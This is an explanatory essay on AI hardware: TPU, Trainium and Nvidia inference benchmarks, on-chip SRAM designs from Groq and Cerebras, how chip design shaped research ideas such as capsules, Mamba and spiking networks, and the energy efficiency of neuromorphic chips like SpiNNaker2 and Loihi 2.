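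SemiAnalysis' *TPU Inference Externalization Full Steam Ahead* (September 2026) contains the first outside results for the Ironwood TPU. In 8-bit arithmetic, Ironwood delivered up to 50% more performance per dollar than Nvidia's B200 and B300. The 8-bit limit makes the hardware comparison fair but leaves out 4-bit arithmetic, in which the B300 is strongest. SemiAnalysis also compared Ironwood with Nvidia's 72-GPU rack, a comparison it called "Apples to Bananas". The Nvidia rack processed prompts and generated answers on separate groups of GPUs, while the TPUs did both jobs on the same chips.

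The Trainium3 test, called AgentX, replays people's real sessions with coding agents. The first set came from 393 sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. *Amazon's Trainium3 Beats Nvidia's GB300 on Cost in New Agent Benchmark* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the median request had about 142,000 input tokens and 444 output tokens. The systems ran GLM-5.2/5.3, a model with 744 billion weights, at 4-bit precision.

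Chen and colleagues found that Trainium3 did more work per dollar than every other chip except Rubin, at every response speed they tested. EconoTimes' *AWS Trainium3 Leads Nvidia GB300 by 4% in AgentX Benchmark* (2026) reports that Trainium3 did up to 2.28 times as much work per dollar as the GB300, but that the GB300 produced its first token sooner.

The roofline rule can account for both findings. At 4 bits, the B300 has more than five times Trainium3's peak arithmetic speed, which helps with long prompts, but only 1.6 times its memory bandwidth, which matters more for generating tokens. A much cheaper chip can therefore be more cost-effective even though users wait longer for an answer to begin. Chen and colleagues add that Trainium3 reaches its full bandwidth even with small transfers, whereas Nvidia's GPUs do not.

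Amazon submitted these results itself, and they are preliminary. The dollar figures are estimates of what each system costs to own and run, so the 2.28-fold advantage goes first to Amazon. Customers who rent Trainium3 get only the part that Amazon passes on to them.

### Groq, Cerebras and memory on the chip

Chips from Groq and Cerebras, another American company, keep a model's weights in memory on the processor itself, unlike the chips in the first table. This memory, called SRAM, takes up far more silicon per bit than separate memory chips do.

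Groq's first chip had 230 megabytes of SRAM with a bandwidth of 80 terabytes a second. A model with 70 billion 8-bit weights fills about 300 of these chips, and each chip can read its weights in 2.9 microseconds. If each chip holds one section of the model and passes its results to the next, a token takes about 0.9 milliseconds to pass through all of them. That allows at most about 1,100 tokens a second for one user, before counting delays between chips. A single Ironwood chip can hold the same model, but its limit is about 100 tokens a second.

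While one token moves along the line, nearly all the other chips are idle unless they are working for other users. Each user's key-value cache also takes up SRAM. With LLaMA 3-70B, a 142,000-token request, the median in AgentX, would need 23 GB of cache and so another 100 chips. This design works well for short requests from people who will pay for speed, but badly for long conversations.

Cerebras makes very large chips so that a model needs fewer of them. A factory normally cuts a disc of silicon, called a wafer, into dozens of dies. Cerebras leaves most of the wafer in one piece and routes signals around defects. Its WSE-3 has 44 GB of SRAM, so the 70-billion-weight model fits on two wafers. Each wafer has a memory bandwidth of 21,000 terabytes a second.

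Mixture-of-experts models are awkward for Cerebras and Groq. *The Everything Store Now Sells Annapurna Silicon* (Xie, Ahmad and Chu, 2026) reports that Amazon's new model Ergo has 1.1 trillion weights and uses 55 billion of them for each token. All the weights must still be in memory. At 4 bits each, they take up 550 GB, which would fit on four Trainium3 chips, 13 Cerebras wafers or about 2,400 of Groq's first chips.

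Nvidia nevertheless decided that it needed this kind of chip, and in December 2025 it took a non-exclusive licence to Groq's technology. Groq's founder, Jonathan Ross, who had worked on Google's first TPU, joined Nvidia, but Groq remained a separate company and kept its cloud service.

Amazon followed in December 2026 with Trainium3SR, a system in which Trainium3 processes the prompt and a new SRAM chip generates the answer. Ergo, a model that Amazon designed together with the chip, produces 400 tokens a second on Trainium3 alone and up to 2,200 on the combined system, as Dotson (2026) reports in *AWS unveils Trainium3SR to bring faster inference*. The higher figure is a peak, and only a limited number of customers can use the system so far.

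### Who uses dedicated chips

Nvidia still has about 70% of the AI chip market, according to Tom's Hardware, which cites a projection that servers with dedicated chips will make up 27.8% of AI server shipments in 2026. Shipments of dedicated chips are projected to grow 44.6% that year, compared with 16.1% for GPUs. If both rates continued, dedicated chips would pass half of all shipments in 2031, though few growth rates in this industry have lasted that long.

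Much of the demand for dedicated chips comes from a few companies. Google trains and serves its Gemini models on TPUs. Anthropic has committed to using up to a million TPUs and had about 500,000 Trainium2 chips running by October 2025. *Amazon's Trainium Takes a Strike at the Training King* (Chen and Patel, 2026) reports that Anthropic serves customers on Trainium2 and Trainium3 and uses them for reinforcement learning, in which a model generates many answers and is rewarded for the good ones. OpenAI has agreed to take 2 gigawatts of Trainium capacity, and Microsoft has served OpenAI's GPT-5.2 models on Maia 200. Meta runs hundreds of thousands of MTIA chips for Facebook and Instagram.

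Amazon plans to expand beyond its own cloud by shipping complete Trainium systems to other companies' data centres from late 2027, according to TechSpot. Its engineers are already testing the chips in buildings that Amazon did not design and with other firms' network equipment. Amazon's chip business, which also includes ordinary processors and networking chips, has passed $25 billion in annualised revenue, according to 金融界's *亚马逊(AMZN.US)AI布局全面提速* (2026).

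Trainium4 should arrive in the second half of 2027, around the time direct sales begin. 智东西's *AWS年终技术演讲炸场！自研AI芯片性能飙10倍，智能体重构云计算底座* (2026) reports that Amazon is targeting ten times Trainium3's computing speed, five times its bandwidth and twice its memory. The bandwidth would be about 24.5 terabytes a second, slightly more than Rubin offers a year earlier. A year ago, the targets were six times the speed and four times the bandwidth. Amazon credits some of the progress to AI agents, which ran hundreds of experiments on the chip's power use and made one important circuit 30% more efficient in under a week.

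The Information reports in *AMD and Google Chip Away at Nvidia as Huang Exit Shakes Customers* that AMD was already gaining customers before Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in late 2026, and it expects the resignation to speed up the shift. But AMD sells GPUs, so its gains reduce Nvidia's share without helping dedicated chips.

### The contest for inference

Inference is the natural market for dedicated chips. Deloitte, a consulting firm, projected that inference would account for two thirds of all AI computing in 2026. Inference is also more predictable than training. Researchers constantly try new model designs and need software that can handle all of them, while a company may serve one design to millions of people for months. Chen and Patel say this is why Trainium succeeded in inference first.

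The companies with the most inference to do can also make chips at cost. Xie and colleagues argue that the "huge markups" charged by Nvidia and other sellers give Amazon an opportunity. TechInsights' *Narrative* (2026) raised its forecast for dedicated chips because Google and Amazon were expanding their plans. It projects that the whole market for AI processors and accelerators will pass $500 billion in 2028, up from $220 billion in 2025. If that is right, GPU sales could keep growing even as GPUs lose market share.

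One argument for GPUs is that companies that make dedicated chips still buy GPUs in large numbers. Amazon's cloud chief, Matt Garman, said in a speech that the company plans to install 2 million more Nvidia GPUs over the next two years (Haranas, 2026, *AWS re:Invent CEO Keynote*). Meta has ordered millions of Nvidia's chips, and Microsoft says it will keep buying from Nvidia and AMD. Some of those GPUs are for training, and Amazon rents many of its GPUs to customers who ask for Nvidia. Even so, these companies would have less reason to order so many if they could replace GPUs cheaply.

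Software still holds smaller customers back. Reactor, a start-up, moved one model to Trainium in a couple of months with the help of Amazon's staff and many AI agents, yet TechSpot reports that the company does most of its work on Nvidia hardware. Chen and Patel like Trainium's new training software but call it "nowhere close" to CUDA in maturity.

Rubin was the only system that beat Trainium3 on work per dollar, and Nvidia can also cut its prices. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of making its products, has been around 75%, so it could halve its prices and still cover that cost. A price cut would badly hurt its profits but remove much of the reason to design a rival chip.

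The supply of advanced packaging is a more immediate limit on dedicated chips. According to Tom's Hardware, Nvidia has secured about 60% of the packaging capacity at TSMC, the main manufacturer of these chips. AMD has another 11%, and Broadcom, which helps to design the TPU and several other dedicated chips, has about 15%. With that allocation, dedicated chips cannot run most of the world's inference soon, even if they are better value. They could still run most of the inference at Google, Amazon and Anthropic, which do enough of it to justify developing their own software and have already reserved the chips.

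## Does the available hardware decide which research ideas succeed?

GPUs and dedicated chips both multiply large, dense matrices (ones with few zeros) far faster than they do anything else. A research idea that depends on some other calculation will run slowly on almost any chip a laboratory can buy. Hooker (2020) warns in *The Hardware Lottery* that researchers may then mistake a good idea for a bad one. She defines a hardware lottery as a case where an idea succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives.

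### The decades between backpropagation and GPUs

Hooker's main example is the deep neural network. By the late 1980s researchers had many-layered networks and backpropagation, the backward pass used to train them. In 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues at Bell Labs used both to read handwritten digits. Most computer scientists ignored deep networks until AlexNet's victory in 2012, and Hooker calls the years in between the "lost decades". She blames the delay largely on CPUs, which were poorly suited to the arithmetic these networks require. A network with a billion connections that had needed 1,000 CPU machines later needed only three GPU servers.

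Deep networks needed large datasets as well as fast hardware. AlexNet learned from 1.2 million labelled pictures in ImageNet, which did not exist before 2009. The neural chips of around 1990 found hardly any buyers, so fast arithmetic alone may not have been enough, though those chips were also very small. We can call deep networks unlucky because they eventually succeeded, but we cannot tell whether an idea that is failing now lacks suitable hardware or is simply a bad idea.

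### Capsule networks

Sara Sabour, Nicholas Frosst and Geoffrey Hinton introduced a trainable form of capsule network in 2017. A unit in an ordinary network outputs one number, such as how strongly part of a picture resembles a nose. A capsule outputs several numbers, which can also describe the nose's position and tilt. If a nose and a mouth both imply a face in the same place, the network treats this as evidence of a face.

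A convolution over capsules can involve many tiny matrix multiplications where an ordinary convolution multiplies single numbers. Barham and Isard (2019) explain in *Machine learning systems are stuck in a rut* that this ran reasonably well on a CPU but badly on GPUs and TPUs. Fast software for those chips consists of a small set of programs, called kernels, that engineers have tuned for standard operations. Compilers can generate kernels for other operations, but these are often slow. Even for an ordinary convolution, an hour of automatic search produced code about eight times slower than a tuned kernel.

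One tool beat a hand-written kernel after 17 minutes, but a whole network needs many kernels that work well together. The fastest practical way to run capsules was to rearrange their data to suit the standard kernels, which meant copying about a hundred times more data than necessary. Barham and Isard call this sudden loss of speed outside the standard operations a "performance cliff".

It is still unclear whether the available hardware held capsules back. A 2018 version made 45% fewer errors than the best earlier result on smallNORB, a set of photographs of toys. On CIFAR-10, a more varied set of small photographs, the 2017 version had an error rate of 10.6% even with seven networks combined, while the best ordinary networks were below 4%. Slow code made every attempt at improvement take longer, so these early scores don't show how good capsules could have become.

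### A loop between chips and models

In an essay for Computer Architecture Today, Amir Yazdanbakhsh and Jan Wassenberg of Google DeepMind describe a feedback loop between chips and models. Chips multiply dense matrices quickly, so researchers choose models made of dense matrices. Those models succeed, and chip designers then devote more of the next chip to the same operation. Models that use other operations therefore give up more speed than they once did. The GPUs that trained AlexNet had no tensor cores, which are units specialised for matrix multiplication, while an H100 gets most of its speed from them.

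Transformers fit this hardware very well. Most earlier language models were recurrent, meaning they read one token at a time and carried a summary forward. Suppose a model trains on 32 texts of 8,000 tokens each. A recurrent network needs 8,000 steps in a row and uses each weight only 32 times per step. By the roofline rule, a GPU would reach about a tenth of its peak speed, unless the weights fit on the chip. A transformer can process all 256,000 tokens together in each layer. Attention adds a lot of arithmetic, since it relates about 32 million pairs of tokens in each text, but most of this is matrix multiplication.

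*The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) argues that transformers' good fit with the available hardware made them cheap and convenient, which attracted more experiments, better tools and more investment, but that this does not prove some rival was superior. *On the Spatiotemporal Dynamics of Generalization in Neural Networks* (2026) goes further, saying that parallelism hides how inefficiently transformers learn from examples, though that paper is promoting its own design.

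The loop can also tie a model to recent chips. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a Chinese mixture-of-experts model, stores its experts' weights as 4-bit numbers. An older generation of AMD chips lacks 4-bit matrix units, so it must unpack those weights while the model runs, according to *DeepSeek-V4-Flash on AMD gfx90a* (2026).

### From Mamba to Mamba-2

State-space models show how researchers change an idea to suit the chip. Like a recurrent network, a state-space model keeps a summary of fixed size, called the state, so its memory does not grow with the text as a key-value cache does. With a state of just one number, each step is

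h_t = a_t × h_(t−1) + b_t × x_t,  y_t = c_t × h_t

where x is the input, h the state and y the output. If a is always 0.5, b and c are 1, and the inputs are 4, 2 and 6, the outputs are 4, then 0.5×4 + 2 = 4, then 0.5×4 + 6 = 8. A single matrix gives the same answers:

| | Weight on 4 | Weight on 2 | Weight on 6 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Token 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
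| Token 3 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 | 8 |

In Albert Gu and Tri Dao's *Mamba* (2023), the multipliers depend on the current token, so the model can retain information from some tokens and discard it from others. Mamba calculates the states with a parallel scan, which combines neighbouring steps, then repeatedly combines the results. Its code keeps the states in fast on-chip memory, but scans do not use matrix units, as *Advancing Intelligent Sequence Modeling* (2025) points out.

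*Transformers are SSMs* (Dao and Gu, 2024) therefore turned to the matrix form. The full matrix grows with the square of the text's length, so Mamba-2 cuts the text into chunks, uses matrices within each chunk and passes the state from one chunk to the next. This was two to eight times faster than Mamba's scan. But a group of numbers in the state had to share one value of *a*, whereas Mamba gave each number its own. Dao and Gu acknowledge that this slightly reduces what the model can express.

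Efficiency had already limited what these models could do. S4, an older design, used complex numbers, which can rotate the state. Mamba and Mamba-2 kept only real multipliers between 0 and 1. A model can track whether a text contains an odd number of 1s by flipping its state at every 1, but a multiplier between 0 and 1 can only shrink the state. A one-layer LSTM, a much older recurrent design, can do this task.

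Lahoti, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mamba-3*, restored the rotations with little extra computation. Their model solved arithmetic tasks almost perfectly, while Mamba-2 did no better than guessing. They also found that Mamba does about 2.5 operations per byte when it generates text, while an H100 needs roughly 295 to reach its peak. One version of Mamba-3 turns the state update into a matrix multiplication, which allows up to four times as much arithmetic in about the same time.

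That version's average accuracy was 2.2 percentage points higher than a transformer's when both had 1.5 billion weights and the same training data. So a recurrent design can beat a transformer at that size, but getting there took several rounds of redesign, much of it to suit matrix units. Several large models now mix layers of this general kind with attention.

### Sparsity in the wrong places

Many of a trained network's weights matter very little. In 2015 Song Han, Bill Dally and colleagues removed about 89% of AlexNet's weights without losing accuracy. In principle, the smaller network needs far less arithmetic.

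A GPU gains little from these zeros because they are scattered. If 90% of weights are zero at random, the chance that a 16-by-16 tile contains only zeros is 0.9²⁵⁶, or about two in a trillion, so the matrix units can almost never skip a tile. A program can store only the nonzero weights, but it must then store their positions too. Xu and colleagues report that this indexing and the uneven division of work can cancel the savings. Nvidia's tensor cores can skip some zeros, but this at most doubles their speed, however many weights are zero.

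Mixture-of-experts models reduce arithmetic in a way that suits GPUs. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that uses 37 billion of its 671 billion weights for each token. It skips the other 94% in large blocks, so the remaining weights still form dense matrices, which GPUs multiply efficiently. Training it takes about 250 billion operations per token, a tenth of what Meta's dense Llama model with 405 billion weights needs.

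### Help from software and from chipmakers

Mixture-of-experts models needed new software to send tokens quickly between GPUs. FlashAttention, which Tri Dao and colleagues published in 2022, is an even clearer case of software removing what looked like a hardware limit. Attention gives each pair of tokens a score, s, and then averages the tokens' values, v, using

output = Σ(eˢ × v) ÷ Σ(eˢ)

Standard code wrote the whole grid of scores to memory. FlashAttention computes the two sums piece by piece on the chip and never stores the grid. In a test on an A100, it did slightly more arithmetic (75 billion operations instead of 67 billion) but cut memory traffic from 40 GB to 4.4 GB. The running time fell from 42 milliseconds to 7.

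Engineers have kept adapting FlashAttention to new chips, and *Hardware-Aware FP4 FlashAttention-4* (2026) adapts its fourth version to 4-bit numbers. They had a clear reason to do this work because FlashAttention made the most popular kind of model faster. Few people had as good a reason to write fast kernels for capsules. Coding agents may now make such kernels easier to write, but even a perfect kernel cannot use tensor cores for an idea that contains no matrix multiplication.

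DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 Nvidia H800s, a version of the H100 with slower links between chips to comply with export rules. The links between servers were about a quarter as fast as those within a server. DeepSeek spread the model's 256 experts over eight servers and let each token use eight experts on at most four of the servers. This halved the worst-case traffic between servers, but it meant that the network partly determined which experts could work together.

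Zhao and colleagues ask chipmakers for more precise running totals in 8-bit arithmetic, tensor cores that can apply a separate scale to each small block of numbers, and a separate processor for communication. During training, communication occupied up to 20 of the 132 groups of cores on each H800 chip. Nvidia's Blackwell chips can already apply the block scales in their tensor cores.

DeepSeek has since worked with Huawei, whose Ascend chips compete with Nvidia's in China. Shan and Patel (2026) write in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* that Huawei lacks a leading AI laboratory to prove its chips, while DeepSeek cannot buy all the computing power it needs. In December 2026 DeepSeek released the code it uses to run V4.1 Flash on Ascend chips (TechNode, *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips*, 2026). So chipmakers do respond to researchers, but mainly to those whose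 models have already succeeded. DeepSeek's requests would also make chips even better suited to the models it already builds.

### Unlucky or worse?

Which design is best can depend on the chip. *Hardware Co-Design Scaling Laws via Roofline Modelling for On-Device LLMs* (2026) compares 1,942 designs for small language models and finds that the best one, including how many experts it should use, depends on which hardware limit applies. A fair test of an idea therefore has to measure quality separately from computing time. Researchers would give two ideas the same data, a similar number of weights, equally careful tuning and as much computing time as each needs. An idea held back only by the hardware would then at least match its rival's quality but take more computing time, while a worse idea would still produce lower quality.

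DeepSeek came close to running this test on LogFMT, a number format that spaces its values evenly on a logarithmic scale. In trials on models with about 7 billion weights, 8-bit LogFMT gave better training accuracy than the usual 8-bit formats. But converting numbers to and from LogFMT on Nvidia's Hopper GPUs could add 50% to 100% to the communication time, so DeepSeek dropped it.

Most ideas never get such a clean trial, because equal tuning is expensive and ideas that run slowly get less of it. Some would also reject the test. Yazdanbakhsh and Wassenberg describe an opposing view, which they trace to Rich Sutton's "bitter lesson", that deep learning won fairly because the methods that make the best use of growing computing power win. That is a good reason to choose a transformer today, but a different chip could change which method uses computing power best.

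### Spiking networks with hardware cost set aside

Spiking networks are an obvious candidate for an idea held back by the available hardware, since GPUs can rarely skip their silent neurons. The table shows how often some spiking and conventional networks correctly identify an ImageNet picture on the first guess. Spikformer comes from Zhou and colleagues (2022), and E-SpikeFormer from Yao and colleagues' *Scaling Spike-Driven Transformer with Efficient Spike Firing Approximation Training* (2025). The conventional networks are vision transformers from He and colleagues (2021). Both He and Yao's teams trained their networks partly by hiding pieces of each picture.

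| Network | Type | Weights (millions) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spikformer | Spiking | 66 | 74.8% |
| E-SpikeFormer | Spiking | 83 | 84.0% |
| E-SpikeFormer | Spiking | 173 | 86.2% |
| ViT-Base | Conventional | 86 | 83.6% |
| ViT-Large | Conventional | 304 | 85.9% |

Spiking networks now match these conventional networks at similar sizes. The best conventional networks reach about 91%, but they have billions of weights and were trained on far more data.

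Spiking networks caught up with conventional ones partly by becoming more like them. E-SpikeFormer's neurons output small whole numbers during training, which suits GPUs, and switch to spikes only after training. A neuron that outputs 3 in training fires three times in use, and adding a weight three times gives the same result as multiplying it by 3. This method discards the precise timing of spikes. It is also coarse, because four time steps can represent only five values (0 to 4), while an 8-bit number can represent 256.

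Results for language are weaker. In 2025 a team at the Chinese Academy of Sciences converted Qwen2.5-7B, a conventional language model, into SpikingBrain-7B, which kept about 90% of the original's performance on benchmarks. The conversion also replaced much of the model's attention, so spikes may not have caused all of the loss.

In 2024, Schöne and colleagues raised the best accuracy on Spiking Speech Commands from 80.7% to 88.4% with a state-space model whose units exchange ordinary numbers instead of spikes. The dataset consists of spoken words converted into spikes, so it should suit spiking networks better than pictures and text, which may be unfair tests of them because neither arrives as spikes.

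The available hardware therefore seems to have held spiking networks back in image recognition, where they match the accuracy of conventional networks of similar size but run inefficiently on GPUs. In these results, they do worse on language and speech even if efficiency is ignored, though they have had far less tuning. Since they are no more accurate in image recognition, the case for using them there depends on how much energy they save on neuromorphic chips.

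## What are brain-like chips, and what have they achieved?

The human brain has about 86 billion neurons and runs on roughly 20 watts, while one H100 GPU can draw 700. Designers of neuromorphic chips think two features of the brain explain much of this difference. Each synapse stores its strength where it acts, so the brain doesn't have to fetch weights from a separate memory. Neurons also send signals only when they fire, so a quiet part of the brain causes little work elsewhere.

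Most neuromorphic chips copy both features with ordinary digital circuits. They divide the memory among many small cores, and the cores send each other short messages that represent spikes.

### The path of a spike

SpiNNaker2, a chip from Dresden University of Technology and the University of Manchester, has 152 small ARM processor cores, each with 128 kilobytes of memory. *The SpiNNaker2 chip* (Scholze, Partzsch and colleagues, 2026) describes how a spike travels through it. Each core simulates a group of neurons and updates their voltages at regular intervals, typically every millisecond. When a neuron's voltage crosses its threshold, the core sends out a 40-bit packet. Thirty-two of those bits identify the neuron that fired, and the packet contains no weight or destination.

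A router in the middle of the chip looks up the neuron's identity in a table of about 16,000 entries. The matching entry lists the cores and neighbouring chips that should receive the packet, and the router sends a copy to each. The chips form a hexagonal grid, so a packet can cross many chips and split only where its targets lie in different directions.

A core that receives the packet queues the sending neuron's identity. At the next step, the core looks up which of its neurons the sender connects to, reads the weight of each connection from its own memory and adds it to the receiving neuron's input. It then updates all its neurons, and any that cross the threshold send their own packets.

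Suppose a neuron has 1,000 targets spread over ten cores. When it fires, the network delivers ten packets, totalling 50 bytes, and the cores read the 1,000 weights from the memory beside them. A silent neuron triggers no packets or weight reads, but its core must still update its voltage at every step.

Intel's Loihi 2 has special circuits for neurons and synapses, while SpiNNaker2 uses software. These circuits and a newer manufacturing process let Loihi 2 fit about a million neurons on a chip, compared with 150,000 for SpiNNaker2, but it supports fewer kinds of algorithm.

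### Analogue neurons

The first neuromorphic chips used analogue circuits that behaved like neurons, rather than calculating the neurons' voltages. In the 1980s, Carver Mead's group at Caltech noticed that the current through a transistor at very low voltage follows equations much like those for the flow of ions in a nerve cell. A capacitor on an analogue chip can therefore hold a neuron's voltage while charge leaks away through a transistor.

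*Digital neuromorphic technology* (Furber, 2023) states that analogue circuits have an intrinsic advantage in energy efficiency. Digital circuits, however, can use the newest manufacturing processes and give the same result every time. Analogue transistors vary slightly, so two neurons with identical settings behave differently and engineers have to calibrate them.

BrainScaleS, built at Heidelberg University, uses analogue neurons for speed. Its first version runs about 10,000 times faster than biology, so it can simulate a day of learning in about nine seconds. This speed comes with low precision. *BrainFreeze*, a paper on superconducting neuromorphic circuits, lists 4 bits per synapse for BrainScaleS, which allows only 16 different connection strengths. Although the neurons are analogue, spikes travel between them as digital messages.

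### What the main machines were for

| Machine | Builder | Neurons | Largest system | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpiNNaker | Manchester | Software on ARM cores | 1 million cores | Simulating brains in real time |
| SpiNNaker2 | Dresden and Manchester | Software on ARM cores, with matrix units | 5 million cores | Brain simulation and sparse AI models |
| BrainScaleS | Heidelberg | Analogue circuits | 20 silicon wafers | Fast experiments on learning |
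| TrueNorth | IBM | Fixed digital circuits | 64 chips | Recognising patterns at low power |
| Loihi 2 | Intel | Programmable digital circuits | 1,152 chips (Hala Point) | Research on algorithms |
| Darwin3 | Zhejiang University | Programmable digital circuits | 960 chips (Darwin Monkey) | Brain simulation and AI research |

SpiNNaker and BrainScaleS, which the Human Brain Project later helped to fund, were mainly tools for neuroscience, whereas IBM wanted to build a new kind of computer. Its SyNAPSE programme, with money from the US defence research agency DARPA, began with 256-neuron chips that could play Pong. According to Scientific American's *A Chip that Thinks Like a Brain* (2011), the goal was a machine with 10 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses that would take up two litres and use about a kilowatt.

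TrueNorth, the programme's main chip, appeared in 2014 with a million neurons and 256 million synapses, and used about 70 milliwatts. Ten thousand such chips would have had the promised number of neurons and used 700 watts, not counting power for the links between them. But they would have had 2.6 trillion synapses, about a fortieth of the goal. The largest system IBM announced, for the US Air Force, had 64 chips.

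Hala Point, which Intel delivered to Sandia National Laboratories in 2024, is about the size of a microwave oven. Intel says it has up to 1.15 billion neurons and 128 billion synapses and uses at most 2,600 watts. That is 2.3 microwatts per neuron, about 10,000 times as much as the brain uses. Intel says the machine can run its neurons 20 times faster than biological ones, which would reduce the ratio to about 500, but its neurons are much simpler than real ones.

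Zhejiang University announced Darwin Monkey, a brain-like computer, in August 2025. The university reports that it has more than 2 billion neurons and 100 billion synapses and uses about 2,000 watts, or roughly a microwatt per neuron. It has fewer neurons than a macaque, which has about 6 billion. Neuron counts are a poor guide to what a machine can do, because even a billion neurons are useless without good values for their connections.

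### NorthPole and the end of spikes at IBM

Dharmendra Modha, who led SyNAPSE, later led the design of NorthPole, which IBM presented in 2023. Like TrueNorth, NorthPole has memory beside each of its cores, of which there are 256, but it does not use spikes. It runs ordinary neural networks with 8-, 4- or 2-bit numbers on a schedule fixed in advance.

IBM reported that NorthPole processed 25 times as many images per joule on the image network ResNet-50 as Nvidia's V100, a GPU made with a similar 12-nanometre process. As with Groq's and Cerebras's chips, the whole network has to fit in on-chip memory, of which NorthPole has about 224 MB. IBM spread a language model with 3 billion weights over 16 NorthPole cards.

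NorthPole is evidence that much of the benefit of copying the brain comes from where the weights are stored. Its results on ResNet-50 don't show that spikes are useless, because spikes should help most when little is happening in the input, and ResNet-50 processes whole pictures in which nearly every pixel matters.

### How much silence a spiking chip needs

Yan, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Reconsidering the Energy Efficiency of Spiking Neural Networks Inference from Analytical Perspectives*, calculate how rarely the units in a spiking network must fire for it to use less energy than an ordinary network. They compare each spiking network with an ordinary network whose units can output the same number of different values. Over five time steps, a spiking unit can fire 0 to 5 times, which gives six possible values, and an ordinary unit can express these in 3 bits.

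Sending a spike takes about 3 picojoules in their model, a figure they take from measurements of Intel's first Loihi chip. It is high because every spike travels as its own packet, with an address. An ordinary network can send its numbers in a steady stream for 0.25 picojoules a bit. If a share s of the neurons fires at each step, the energy to deliver one input is

spiking network: 5 steps × s × 3 picojoules = 15s

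ordinary network: 3 bits × 0.25 picojoules = 0.75

The two are equal when s is 5%.

| Neurons firing at each step | Spiking network (picojoules) | Compared with the ordinary network |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.015 | 50 times less |
| 1% | 0.15 | 5 times less |
| 5% | 0.75 | Equal |
| 10% | 1.5 | Twice as much |
| 20% | 3 | 4 times as much |

Above a firing rate of about 8%, the chip would use less energy if it sent its spikes as a steady stream too, which takes 1.25 picojoules however many neurons fire. This estimate covers only the energy used to move signals. Yan and colleagues also count reading the weights, doing the arithmetic and storing each neuron's voltage, and put the break-even point at 5.7%. With two steps instead of five it rises to 10.4%, but two steps allow only three output values.

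Trained spiking networks tend to fall near or above the break-even point. Yan and colleagues measured the spike rates of a spiking version of VGG16, an image-recognition network, on the CIFAR-10 set of small photographs and put them into their energy model. With three steps, 5.5% of neurons fired at each step and the network used 1% less energy than the ordinary version, but it identified only 82% of the pictures. With seven steps, accuracy rose to 93%, but the spike rate rose to 8.2% and the network used 2.2 times as much energy as the ordinary version.

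Activity in the brain is much sparser. If cortical neurons fire about once a second, only 0.1% of them fire in any given millisecond (the first row of the table). No one has trained an image or language network to work that sparsely with competitive accuracy.

A chip also uses power when no neurons are firing. At its lower voltage, SpiNNaker2 draws 235 milliwatts with all its cores idle and 425 milliwatts with all of them running a standard processor test. Leaving the cores idle therefore saves at most 45% of the power. Switching them off reduces the total to 75 milliwatts.

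A spike is either present or absent, so a chip running a spiking network can add a weight instead of multiplying it, which saves a little energy. Supporters often give this as another reason for the networks' low energy use, but *All in one timestep* (2025) cites an estimate that the arithmetic at the connections accounts for only 1% of the energy of a spiking VGG16.

### SpiNNaker2 against the A100

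Scholze and colleagues ran parts of ordinary 8-bit networks, without spikes, on SpiNNaker2 and on Nvidia's A100.

| Part of network | SpiNNaker2 energy (millijoules) | A100 energy (millijoules) | SpiNNaker2 time (milliseconds) | A100 time (milliseconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small fully connected layer, one input | 0.064 | 1.33 | 0.11 | 0.012 |
| Convolution | 2.2 | 7.0 | 3.0 | 0.053 |
| Large matrix multiplication | 17.1 | 4.2 | 24.5 | 0.034 |

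SpiNNaker2 used a twentieth of the A100's energy on the small layer, but on the large multiplication it used four times as much and took 720 times as long. The small layer used little of the A100's capacity, yet the A100 still drew more than 100 watts, while SpiNNaker2 drew 0.6 watts. SpiNNaker2's advantage here comes from its low power draw at light load, not from spikes.

The efficiency advantage disappears at full load. SpiNNaker2 performed up to 2.8 trillion 8-bit operations per joule when its data was already on the chip. Dividing the H100's peak speed by its rated power gives about the same figure, although the H100 benefits from a much newer manufacturing process.

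The Dresden group has also run a small language model on SpiNNaker2. The model is a recurrent network whose units send a number only when their value crosses a threshold. Processing one input at a time, SpiNNaker2 used 0.065 joules per inference, 18 times less than the 1.19 joules used by an A100, but took eight times as long.

### A language model on Loihi 2

Abreu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Neuromorphic Principles for Efficient Large Language Models on Intel Loihi 2*, went further with a model of 370 million weights. The model is recurrent, and nearly all of its weights have one of three values (−c, 0 and c), so it needs additions where a transformer needs matrix multiplications. The researchers put each of its 24 blocks on its own Loihi 2 chip and compared this system with GPUs that also served a single user. The scores are averages over six tests of reasoning and general knowledge.

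| Hardware | Model | Tokens a second | Millijoules per token | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 Loihi 2 chips | Recurrent, 370 million weights | 41.5 | 405 | 39.8% |
| Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano | Qwen, 500 million | 13–15 | 785–1,200 | 51.1% |
| Nvidia H100 | Recurrent, 370 million | 13 | about 10,000 | 39.6% |
| Nvidia H100 | Transformer, 370 million | 21–23 | 5,500–8,200 | 41.1% |

The Loihi system was almost three times as fast as the Jetson, a small GPU module for robots and cameras, and used at most about half as much energy per token. Model quality is a bigger problem. Most of the multiple-choice tests have four options and the rest have two, so guessing would score about 33%. Qwen scored about 18 points above that, and the model on Loihi only about 6. The researchers obtained the Loihi score by imitating the chip's number formats on a GPU, and they expect that better training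 would close much of the gap.

The energy figure leaves out the layers that turn tokens into lists of numbers and back, which would need about seven more chips. The researchers had estimated 59 millijoules per token from tests on one chip, but the 24-chip system used almost seven times that. They hope to get close to the estimate with further work.

The H100 is a poor baseline for this task. The model takes up 0.74 GB at 16 bits, so by the roofline rule the H100's memory bandwidth could support about 4,500 tokens a second. It generated only 13, or 0.3% of that, probably because of launch delays like those in Chen's single-user tests. Batching would also reduce the GPU's energy per token. If the power and the time per step barely changed, an H100 serving 25 users at once would match Loihi on that measure. On prompts of 16,000 tokens, which the H100 processes in parallel, it already used only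 a quarter of Loihi's energy.

Abreu and colleagues' result is still useful for a device that serves one person, such as a robot or a phone. But Loihi 2's "spikes" can carry whole numbers of up to 32 bits, and this model relies on that. The system's advantage, like NorthPole's, comes mainly from storing the weights beside the cores.

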